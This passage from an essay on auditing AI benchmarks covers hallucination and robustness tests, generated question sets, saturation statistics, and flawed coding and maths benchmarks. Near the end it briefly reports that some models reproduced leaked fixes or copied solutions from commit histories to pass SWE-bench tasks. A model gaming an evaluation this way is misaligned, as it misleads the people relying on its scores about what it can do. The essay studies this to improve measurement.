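| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 86.4% |

The last column needs the first beside it. Llama-3.1-8B looks cautious on invented names, but it also declines most questions about real things.

Bang and colleagues ran each model three times, and the standard deviation of each model's error rate on the real questions averaged 1.01 points. With 5,000 questions per run, the random choice of questions alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so regeneration adds hardly any more noise. Two versions should share only about 11% of their pages if the ten levels are equally large.

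People also checked 250 answers from the answer key against the source text and found 97.2% correct, which suggests that between about 1.4% and 5.7% of all the answers are faulty. They didn't check whether any question had other correct answers that the source text leaves out.

Developers can still game the task, although Bang and colleagues call it "ungameable". The code and source pages are public, so a developer can generate any number of practice questions, and a fact learned from one version of the test remains useful in the next. The test also assumes that models have trained on Wikipedia, an assumption that *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* calls a documented approximation. One Llama model writes the questions, supplies the correct answers and judges the responses, which could favour other Llama models. Repeating the test with another company's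 model in all three roles would show whether it does.

### Searching for failures

Fuzzing tests software by feeding a program many automatically altered inputs until something breaks. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, apply this idea to vision-language models. They start with 2,170 questions about images and alter both the text and the images, for example by adding irrelevant sentences, a false appeal to authority, or stickers in the background.

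A search program looks for the combinations of changes that produce the most hallucinations. In one version, it next tries the combination with the highest value of

average hallucination score + k × √(ln(t + 1)/n),

where t is the number of trials so far, n is the number with this combination, and k sets how strongly the search favours combinations it has rarely tried. Fuzzing raised the measured hallucination rate from 29.8% to 36.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 28.2% to 34.2% for GPT-5.2.

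These rates don't estimate how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use, because the program looked for bad cases. The alterations also increased the average prompt length from 122 to 2,042. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that longer prompts often lead to longer answers, and recommend accounting for length.

The scorer is a bigger worry. On human-labelled responses, it had a recall of 90.5%, an F1 of 0.683 and an accuracy of 74.1%, which together imply that it flagged about a third of the clean responses. A search that maximises the measured rate will find changes that cause scoring errors as readily as changes that cause model errors. With so many false alarms, a six-point rise could come from either. Fuzzing is still useful for finding candidate failures. An auditor can have people confirm them and then run all models on the same confirmed set.

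### Accepting a generator

Before relying on a generator, an auditor can put it through four checks:

1. Have people audit a random sample of its items, separately for each rule and each answer.
2. Include the same anchor items, a fixed set of well-checked questions, in every version.
3. Generate two versions independently and compare the scores of the same models on both.
4. Freeze every version that produces a published score, and give it a name.

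The audit has to be repeated for every new generator. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, had language models write 16,669 test items and then filtered out the faulty ones. They discarded 3.5% of GPT-5 mini's items and 14.1% of those from a Qwen3 model. The generators with more discarded items also tended to write items that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones (a correlation of −0.62), though with only six generators that could be chance. Even so, a low score can come from broken questions. For image tests like ODE, the auditors should list every object they see before they read the answer key.

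Anchor items help separate a change in difficulty from a difference between models. Suppose model A scored 80% on 500 anchors and 75% on last year's other items, and model B scores 80% on the same anchors and 68% on this year's other items. The two models are probably about equally good, and the new items about seven points harder. With several thousand other items in each version, the seven-point estimate has a margin of error of about five points. The anchors should stay private, because leaked anchors would make new items look harder than they are.

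The third check requires knowing how much two versions would differ by chance. If each has 5,000 independent items and a model answers half of them correctly, the formula applied to GSM-Symbolic gives a standard error of one point for the difference, so the model's two scores should usually be within two points. The average over all models and their ranking should also stay about the same. HalluLens comes close to this standard. ODE's two sets of long-tail images fail it, because the average rises by 29 points and the rankings are almost unrelated. The items also have to be independent, and ODE's may not be. If its 808 images came from 40 pairs, each pair appeared in about 20 images, and one badly drawn pair could affect all 20.

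When each new item replaces a particular old one, the auditor should also check fidelity by comparing the marks item by item, as Sun and colleagues did.

Comparing versions from different generators can also reveal favouritism, where a model scores higher on items written by its own company's models. Zheng and colleagues subtract a model's average score on other companies' items from its average on its own company's items. A positive difference may only mean that its company's items are easier, so the auditor should calculate the difference on the same two sets of items for other companies' models and see whether it is smaller.

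Freezing each version of a generated benchmark matters because one benchmark name can refer to many question sets. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses new questions generated with HalluLens's public code, so its results and the original ones come from different items. A published score should come with the version's name and date, the generator and its settings, and the judge. Benchmark makers can keep the newest version private and release its items once a replacement is ready, so others can check the old scores. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of AI systems that repair software, recommends static tests for comparing methods and dynamic ones for the latest models, where contamination is the main concern. A generator with frozen versions can serve both purposes.

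## Separating the score from general capability

A hallucination test can pass every check so far and still rank models in the same order as a general exam. Its score would then add nothing to what a buyer could learn from a test of knowledge and reasoning. The auditor checks for this by running the same models on several other benchmarks and comparing the results.

Psychologists look for two patterns in such a comparison. Tests of the same property should agree, which is called convergent evidence, and tests of different properties should agree less, which is called discriminant evidence. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the standard tool in 1959, a table of correlations among several properties, each tested by several methods. In the small invented example below, a higher score is better on every test.

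| | Hallucination A | Hallucination B | Robustness A | Robustness B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination B | 0.70 | | | |
| Robustness A | 0.52 | 0.50 | | |
| Robustness B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.75 | |
| General capability | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Both pairs look fine at first. The two hallucination tests agree at 0.70 and the two robustness tests at 0.75, while correlations between the two properties are about 0.5. But both hallucination tests correlate more strongly with general capability than with each other. A partial correlation estimates how far tests A and B would agree among models of equal capability C:

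partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)).

For the hallucination tests, this is (0.70 − 0.85 × 0.80) / √(0.2775 × 0.36), or 0.06. For the robustness tests, it is 0.63. Capability explains nearly all the agreement between the hallucination tests, but the robustness tests share something besides capability. The formula assumes linear relationships and a capability score measured without error. If that score is noisy, some of the effect of capability remains in the result.

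### Agreement that comes from the format

The "something else" may be the format of the tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that gave unreliable rankings, and grouped the benchmarks under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, bias and refusal. The concepts don't include hallucination or robustness, but the same method can be applied to them.

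Tests of refusal, bias and safety detection often had correlations near or below zero with other tests of the same concept. Knowledge and reasoning tests correlated with each other about as strongly as with tests of their own kind. When Desai and colleagues tried to predict the correlation between two benchmarks, a shared format (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, or free answers graded by a language model) had a coefficient of 0.275, and a shared concept only 0.138. Some of this may be because format and concept overlap, since refusal tests tend to be graded by a language model and reasoning tests don't. But a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests graded by a model.

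For hallucination, agreement between POPE and another yes-or-no test is weak convergent evidence, because a model that habitually answers "yes" would do badly on both. Agreement between POPE and a captioning test would be more convincing.

Desai and colleagues also check a single benchmark by taking the average size of its correlations with tests of a rival concept and subtracting the average size of its correlations with other tests of the concept it claims to measure. For accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported bias test, the average was 0.15 higher for reasoning tests than for bias tests, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct option is "not answerable", and a model can miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. Developers of a new hallucination test could do the same check by running only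 their own test on some of the 53 models, because the models' other scores are public.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. Their title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They built a capability score in three steps:

1. Run 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.
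2. Rescale each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models (the first principal component).

The capability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks and was then rank-correlated with each safety benchmark. The benchmark under audit must be left out of the capability score, or it will be partly correlated with itself. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index would therefore be a poor capability score for auditing AA-Omniscience, which makes up 15% of the index.

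The table gives their results for the properties closest to hallucination and robustness. The calibration tests are compared with accuracy on the same questions, and the image tests with accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test | Intended property | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Brier score on MMLU | calibration | 0.96 |
| RMS calibration error on MMLU | calibration | 0.20 |
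| ANLI (text written to fool earlier models) | robustness | 0.82 |
| Adversarial GLUE | robustness | 0.66 |
| Jailbreak prompts written by people | resistance to attack | −0.31 |
| Jailbreak prompts refined by a model (TAP) | resistance to attack | −0.43 |
| ImageNet-A | robustness | 0.98 |
| Small computed changes to pixels (PGD) | resistance to attack | −0.42 |

The 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so by that standard TruthfulQA is as much a capability test as any of them. Adversarial GLUE's correlation with capability was 0.66, close to the 0.62 for the ordinary GLUE tasks it came from, so the altered wording did little to separate the test from capability.

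Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The two calibration measures differ because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. If c is the confidence a model states and p the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, the score is the average of

(p − c)² + p(1 − p),

and lower is better. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model B is right 95% of the time but always states 85%. It scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575, which looks far better although its confidence is ten points off. RMS calibration error is the square root of the average of the first term alone, so it is 0 for A and 0.10 for B.

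### A property can improve with capability and still be real

A model that knows more has fewer gaps to fill with inventions, so we should expect some correlation between capability and truthfulness even if the test is perfect. Similarly, children's reading and arithmetic both improve with age, but this doesn't make a reading test invalid. We therefore can't tell from a high correlation whether a test measures only capability or is a sound test of a property that capability improves.

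Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They argue that if a sound safety benchmark tracks capability, the property it measures will probably improve in later models anyway, so safety researchers should work on something else. That advice is about research priorities, and a hospital choosing a model still needs to know how often it hallucinates, whatever the cause. The correlation matters more to the hospital when a developer presents a higher TruthfulQA score as evidence of special work on honesty, because a larger model would probably have scored higher without that work.

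A low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good either, as Ren and colleagues also point out. A test that gave random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

Holding the model fixed is a better way to separate the two explanations. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score, which is misleading in comparisons between models, may isolate calibration well in comparisons of calibration methods on a single model. For a hallucination test, an auditor could run one model with and without an instruction to decline when unsure. The instruction doesn't change what the model knows, so if the model states fewer falsehoods and the score doesn't move, the test isn't measuring hallucination.

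### Whether robustness is just accuracy

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* argues that once models master a task, they also become robust to rewordings. The researchers ran nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, in 24 configurations that varied the wording, worked examples, temperature and other settings. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Across models and datasets, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness, and the researchers conclude that robustness may deserve less separate study.

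On IMDB, an easy set of film reviews, models were right 95% to 97% of the time and fully consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions. If a model had the same chance p of answering each question correctly in each of the 24 configurations, independently of the others, it would be right in all 24 on a share p²⁴ of the questions, or only 38% for p = 0.96. The models clearly beat that baseline, but so would any model that is reliably more accurate on some questions than on others.

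The 92.4% also combines differences between datasets with differences between models. Models answer accurately and consistently on easy datasets and do neither on hard ones, which is enough to produce a high figure. Someone choosing between two models for one task needs to know whether equally accurate models are equally robust, and the paper includes a counterexample. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in performance, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions, that gap is too large to be chance. The study also left out closed models and deliberate attacks. For deliberate attacks, Ren and colleagues found that robustness was negatively related to capability.

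### Effective robustness

Instead of arguing about whether accuracy explains robustness, an auditor can subtract the part that it explains. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the remainder effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed inputs − β(accuracy on the ordinary inputs),

where β(x) is the accuracy on the changed inputs that we would expect from a standard model with accuracy x on the ordinary ones. To find β, they plot standard models by their two accuracies and fit a line, after converting each accuracy a to log(a/(1 − a)).

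In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the changed inputs, but it loses 14 points instead of five. Suppose the changed inputs halve a standard model's odds of answering correctly. Odds of 4 to 1 (80%) become 2 to 1, so the first model should get 66.7%. Odds of 9 to 1 (90%) become 4.5 to 1, so the second should get 81.8%. The first model's effective robustness is therefore 75 − 66.7, or +8.3 points, and the second's is 76 − 81.8, or −5.8 points.

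Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers, 86 of which had been treated to make them more robust. Standard models' accuracy on the original ImageNet test predicted their accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, and the treatments made little difference on most natural changes in the images. Training on much more data sometimes helped, by about one to two points on new collections of photographs.

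Positive effective robustness isn't always useful, because a treatment can raise it by lowering ordinary accuracy. Classifiers trained to resist pixel attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one set of neighbouring video frames. But among those based on one common design, accuracy on the changed frames averaged 8.5 points lower than without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this change in accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

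### How label errors reverse the result

Effective robustness is often only a few points, so it is sensitive to errors in the answer key. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo fitted the line for ImageNet-Hard on 67 classifiers trained in the usual way and applied it to 22 models that match images to text and did not have that training. With the original answers, the 22 models averaged 3.7 points below the line, which made them look less robust than expected. With corrected answers and a refitted line, they averaged 2.1 points above it.

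The rise in the average is more certain than its change from negative to positive. On the half of the benchmark that people had relabelled, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative. On the other half it rose from +6.5 to +14.7, but there two vision-language judges chose the corrected labels from classes that an image-text model had helped to propose. Guo suggests, but did not test, that the original errors may hurt these models most because the benchmark's makers used one of them, CLIP, to select the images.

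The corrections also reordered the models far more on effective robustness than on accuracy. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between the rankings based on the original and corrected answers, tau was 0.90 for accuracy and 0.51 for effective robustness.

### Models of hidden capabilities

A table of correlations compares two tests at a time, and a single capability score assumes that one number is enough. Latent factor models use all the scores together to estimate several capabilities that nobody observes directly. Such a model assumes

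x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of one AI model's test scores, f the list of its capabilities, L a table of how strongly each test depends on each capability, and e the error peculiar to each test. Two hallucination tests would have convergent evidence if both depended strongly on the same capability, and discriminant evidence if the robustness tests depended on it less.

A language model's size affects almost all its scores, so the largest factor may just reflect size. Scaling laws take the opposite approach and predict scores from size or training compute. A newer version, observational scaling laws, predicts them from principal components of other scores. But principal components have no separate term for e, the part of a score specific to one test, so a test's quirks end up in the capability estimate. Ren and colleagues' capability score has the same weakness.

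Ryan Kearns' thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* combines the two approaches. It keeps the equation above and adds

f = w log n + ε,

where n is the number of parameters, w how much each capability grows with size, and ε what size doesn't explain. It also converts each score x to log((x − c)/(1 − x)), where c is the score from guessing, because scores rise along an S-shaped curve as models grow.

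Kearns fitted this to 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, or 0.48 after allowing for model size. In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In the combined model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. The dominant factor in the ordinary model seems to have come largely from fitting straight lines to curved data, because converting the scores without adding size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. Kearns concludes instead that this factor was a stand-in for size.

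The second experiment hid one task at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it. The average squared error was 1.156 for the combined model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone. The difference between the first two isn't significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of that difference comes from a single task. The combined model is promising for audits because it separates a test's own error from what the test shares with others, but these results don't establish that it predicts better than observational scaling laws. The data also didn't include any hallucination or safety tests.

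### Whether hallucination benchmarks agree

There is little direct evidence on this. The best comes from *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new test items for safety, privacy and hallucination. Its hallucination test and existing static ones ranked 77.9% of 190 model pairs in the same order. Chance would give 50%, and if there are no ties, 77.9% corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.56. For comparison, *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a tau of 0.85 between two reasoning benchmarks, DROP and BIG-Bench Hard.

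Noise in the new test probably doesn't explain the lower figure. When the researchers regenerated its questions using a different panel of models to guide their difficulty, the two versions ranked models almost identically (tau = 0.969). The static tests may be noisier or contaminated, or they may measure something else. General capability could explain even the 0.56, since the comparison doesn't control for it.

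We should also expect these tests to disagree because of how they are built. As *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* explains, TruthfulQA tests for repeated misconceptions, FActScore checks separate facts in long texts, and HALoGEN distinguishes faulty recall from errors in the source knowledge and from fabrication. Even within HalluLens, GPT-4o has a slightly lower error rate than Llama-3.1-8B on real facts, but Llama does clearly better on the test about invented things.

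Scorers and prompts add to the disagreement. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) compared automatic measures of hallucination and found significant agreement on only one collection of conversations. One measure had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4's verdicts. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that results on eight hallucination benchmarks depend heavily on the choice of prompt. *Benchmark^2* lists one of the eight, CommonsenseQA, as a test of general reasoning. The jangle fallacy is psychologists' term for assuming that two things differ because they have different names.

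Combining such tests into one score can hide the agreement between an individual test and other benchmarks. In *SSP-Bench*, the ranking by a combined static safety score had a tau of −0.016 with the ranking on the new safety test, while the ranking by just the part that measured refusal of adversarial requests had a tau of 0.670. An auditor should therefore correlate the separate parts of a hallucination benchmark with other tests before looking at its total.

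### Few independent models

Like HQM's coefficients, these correlations come from few models, many of them related. Even with 26 independent models, the 95% interval around TruthfulQA's 0.81 would run from about 0.62 to 0.91, and the interval around −0.31 for human-written jailbreaks would include zero. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models belong to 31 families, allow for related models by resampling whole families.

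Different model families aren't fully independent either, because developers train on much the same web pages and sometimes on the outputs of one another's models. Benchmarks can also share data. POPE and CHAIR both use COCO photographs, so their scores could agree partly because some models were trained on those photographs.

The choice of models matters as much as their number. Suppose a hallucination test correlates at 0.80 with capability across all models, and an auditor looks only at leading models, whose capability varies half as much. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation falls to about 0.55. The test would seem more distinct from capability only because the sample had changed.

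The relation between a benchmark's scores and general capability can change as models improve. Desai and colleagues found similar patterns in models released before and after October 2024, which supports their broad conclusions. On ImageNet-A, however, the relation did change. Its images were selected because a classifier, ResNet-50, got them wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, whatever their exact accuracy, while above that point scores rise steeply with ordinary accuracy. An auditor who tested only the weaker models would have found almost no relation to capability, but by 2024 Ren and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.98.

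## Judging saturation and deciding whether to repair, replace or retire

As models improve, the best scores on a benchmark tend to bunch together. This may be because the models have mastered the task, because faulty items hold every score down, or because the test has too few items to separate models that differ. The leaderboard looks much the same in all three cases, but the test needs repair only if it has faulty items, and needs more items only if it has too few.

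An auditor can usually find out why scores have leveled off by reading the items that the best models fail. If nobody can fairly pass a share w of the items, a model that does everything right scores about 1 − w. So when scores level off at 85%, the auditor should check whether the remaining failures come from the models or from faulty items. On a solved task, few failures remain, and models do about as well on fresh items of the same kind. If the failed items are sound and each model fails different ones, the models may well differ, and a larger test could separate them.

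Scores can also level off because people disagree about what a good answer is. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) found that top scores on saturated maths benchmarks are near perfect, while scores on most writing benchmarks and two sets of ambiguous questions, Natural Questions and QuAC, level off well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that the prompts in these lower-scoring benchmarks don't contain enough information to determine the preferred answer. A faulty key or an overly strict scorer would also make scores level off below the maximum, so the auditor still has to read the failures.

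### Error bars for a score and for a difference

If we treat the items as a random sample of those the makers could have written, a score p on n items has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 92% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of 1.7 points either way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score.

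The formula works badly on small tests and near the ceiling. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right has a standard error of zero, which implies that its true accuracy is certainly 100%. For the same result, the Wilson interval from the section on answer keys runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 items and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

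For the difference between two separate samples, the formula applied to GSM-Symbolic combines the two standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If model A scores 92% and model B 90% on 1,000 items, this gives 1.28 points. The two-point gap is then only 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But the models answered the same items, and the formula ignores that. Let b be the number of items that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. The paired standard error is

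√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If b is 40 and c is 20, the paired standard error is 0.77 points, and the same gap is 2.6 standard errors. Pairing gives a smaller standard error because an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores and hardly affects the difference between them. If the models had failed independently, they would have differed on about 164 items instead of 60, and the paired formula would also have given 1.28 points.

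Leaderboards rarely publish the results for each item that are needed to calculate the paired standard error of a difference between two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, this error is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one score. If this rule of thumb also holds for an index that subtracts wrong answers, the top two AA-Omniscience scores (67 and 65) are still too close to rank, but the gap between the first and the third (64) is probably real.

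Testers can also reduce the effect of randomness in a model's answers by averaging the scores of several answers per item. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 items, Wang finds that an unpaired comparison of two models near 50% needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. An auditor who suspects a test is too small can therefore try averaging before anyone writes new items.

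When items are related, scores are less certain than the simple formula indicates. POPE has six questions about each photograph, and a model that misreads a photograph may get several of them wrong. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds up the errors within each group before combining the groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. For POPE it could be up to √6, or about 2.4, times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates paired and clustered standard errors.

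Miller's sample-size formula helps to decide whether a test is too small for a particular claim. If v is the share of items on which two models get different marks and δ is the true gap, a test has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference when

n ≈ 7.85 × v/δ².

Suppose one model hallucinates on 1% of items and another on 0.5%. The test needs about 1,600 items if the second model fails only on items that the first also fails (v = 0.5%), and about 4,700 if their failures never overlap (v = 1.5%). Halving the error rate might matter a great deal to a hospital, even though both models would appear to have solved the benchmark, with leaderboard scores of 99% and 99.5%.

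### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turned the bunching of top scores into a number. They take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, and calculate

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the five best models have equal scores and approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. An index below 0.01 counts as very low saturation, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, and 0.9 or more as very high.

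The effective sample size, n_eff, matters most, and it defaults to the square root of the number of items. For a benchmark with 1,000 items and top-five scores from 0.92 to 0.89, the default n_eff is 31.6, which gives an SE of 0.0736, an R of 0.41 and an index of 0.85, which is high. If n_eff is set to 1,000 instead, SE is 0.0131, R is 2.29 and the index is 0.005, which is very low.

Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise always look unsaturated. This is a reasonable way to put them all on one scale, but it treats a 1,000-item test as though it had 32 items, so the index can't serve as a significance test. When they used the full number of items instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% kept their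 label.

The table shows five of their cases. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the gap in standard errors when every item is counted. A gap below 1.96 could be due to chance.

| Benchmark | Gap, first to fifth | Index | Label | Gap in standard errors, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 points | 0.99 | very high | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | very high | 1.4 |
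| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 points | 0.77 | high | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.7 points | 0.55 | moderate | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 points | 0.22 | low | 8.7 |

LiveCodeBench counts as highly saturated, but it can still separate the best model from the fifth-best. On MATH-500 and LiveBench, the top five models are indistinguishable by either calculation, and the next step would be a paired comparison.

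The index also doesn't show whether a task is solved or progress has stalled, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. MATH-500's top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, while LiveBench's top five scored about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call LiveBench's case stagnation, meaning that the top models are indistinguishable but may still have room to improve.

### Results for 60 benchmarks

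Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 with very high saturation. The sensitivity check above showed that the count of 29 depends heavily on the default sample size, so it is weak evidence that half of all benchmarks have stopped working.

When the researchers analysed many benchmark properties together, age and test size were the most consistently associated with saturation. When age was considered alone, the trend was modest and not statistically significant, with 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old.

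Part of the association with size comes from the index's formula. If the benchmark in the worked example had 4,000 items and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.85 to 0.72. Larger tests do separate models better, but this study can't show how much better.

The study included too few private benchmarks to tell us whether privacy helps prevent saturation. It found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and Akhtar and colleagues advise makers not to rely on secrecy alone, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the saturation rate among private benchmarks in general would run from 15% to 85%. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which suggests that expert authorship may help, although experts may also choose harder subjects.

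The researchers excluded benchmarks with images, so the results don't cover POPE or its relatives.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 SWE-bench tasks, each based on a real bug in open-source software. The model receives a description of the bug but not the tests that check the fix. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each candidate task. By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

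OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails.

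That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full set. A model that failed only these would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could fairly get. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, and tasks whose tests accept a bad fix would mostly be among those it passed. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations, gives an earlier error estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

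OpenAI also found leakage, since GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the official repair or details of the description for some tasks. Leakage makes the faulty tests worse, because a model that remembers an unstated name can pass a test that requires it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on the software's later release notes. Near the ceiling, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory of the tasks rather than better programming.

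OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of leakage, but it hadn't yet audited the new tasks in the same way. It published the results of such an audit in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

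*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two estimates are higher, but they also count tasks whose tests are too lenient. Excluding the tasks for which leniency was the main fault lowers them to about 23% and 25%.

Lenient tests also help explain why the best score had reached 80.3%, well above the apparent ceiling of 70%. A model with that score passes 587 tasks. Even if those include all 482 that the engineers didn't call broken, at least 105 must be ones they did. Copying may also have raised some models' scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

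### FrontierMath's repair

Epoch AI instead repaired FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems that experts wrote and largely kept private. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, people then checked the benchmark, and Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. These changes affected 42% of the original 350 problems and left 338 in the benchmark.

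Scores rose, but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts. This is what we would expect if the errors had little to do with which model was answering. The problems have open answers, so a model's correct answer will rarely match a wrong key. If a share w of the keys is wrong, a model with true accuracy A scores about

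A(1 − w).

If w is 40%, a model that can solve 90% of the problems scores 54%, and one that can solve 20% scores 12%. The models' ranking doesn't change, but both scores are far too low.

The repair therefore mattered more for claims about what models can do than for claims about which one is best. Benjamin Todd's comparison of AI forecasts with results, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), reports that models reached 94% on FrontierMath by September. With errors in 42% of the problems, a model that answered everything correctly might have scored as low as 58%, and observers could have mistaken that score for the limit of its ability.

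Now that a model has scored 94% on FrontierMath, the benchmark can no longer separate the best models well. If that score is for the 285 private problems in the three easier tiers, the model failed only about 17 of them, and the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, which complicates comparisons between its models and others.

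Epoch AI has since built a harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), from 68 mathematical problems that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks the proof, so the benchmark needs no answer key. GPT-6 Astra, the best of five models, solved two problems, or 3%. With so few problems in the test, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 10%, and the test can't rank models that solve one or two each. It may not stay hard for long, as Epoch AI lists 17 of the 68 as solved by late October, counting solutions by anyone.

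### Choosing between the three

Repair is the best choice when the items are still mostly secret, the faults are fixable and the best models would still score differently on a corrected version. FrontierMath met the first two conditions, since its reviewers could correct 135 of 147 faulty problems. An auditor can check the third with little effort by rescoring the models on the items that passed review. If the top models all score near 100% on those, correcting the rest will make the scores more accurate but won't help rank the models.

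POPE's answer key is also worth repairing, and *RePOPE* has already made most of the repairs, but the top two models' scores on the corrected key differ by only 0.1 points.

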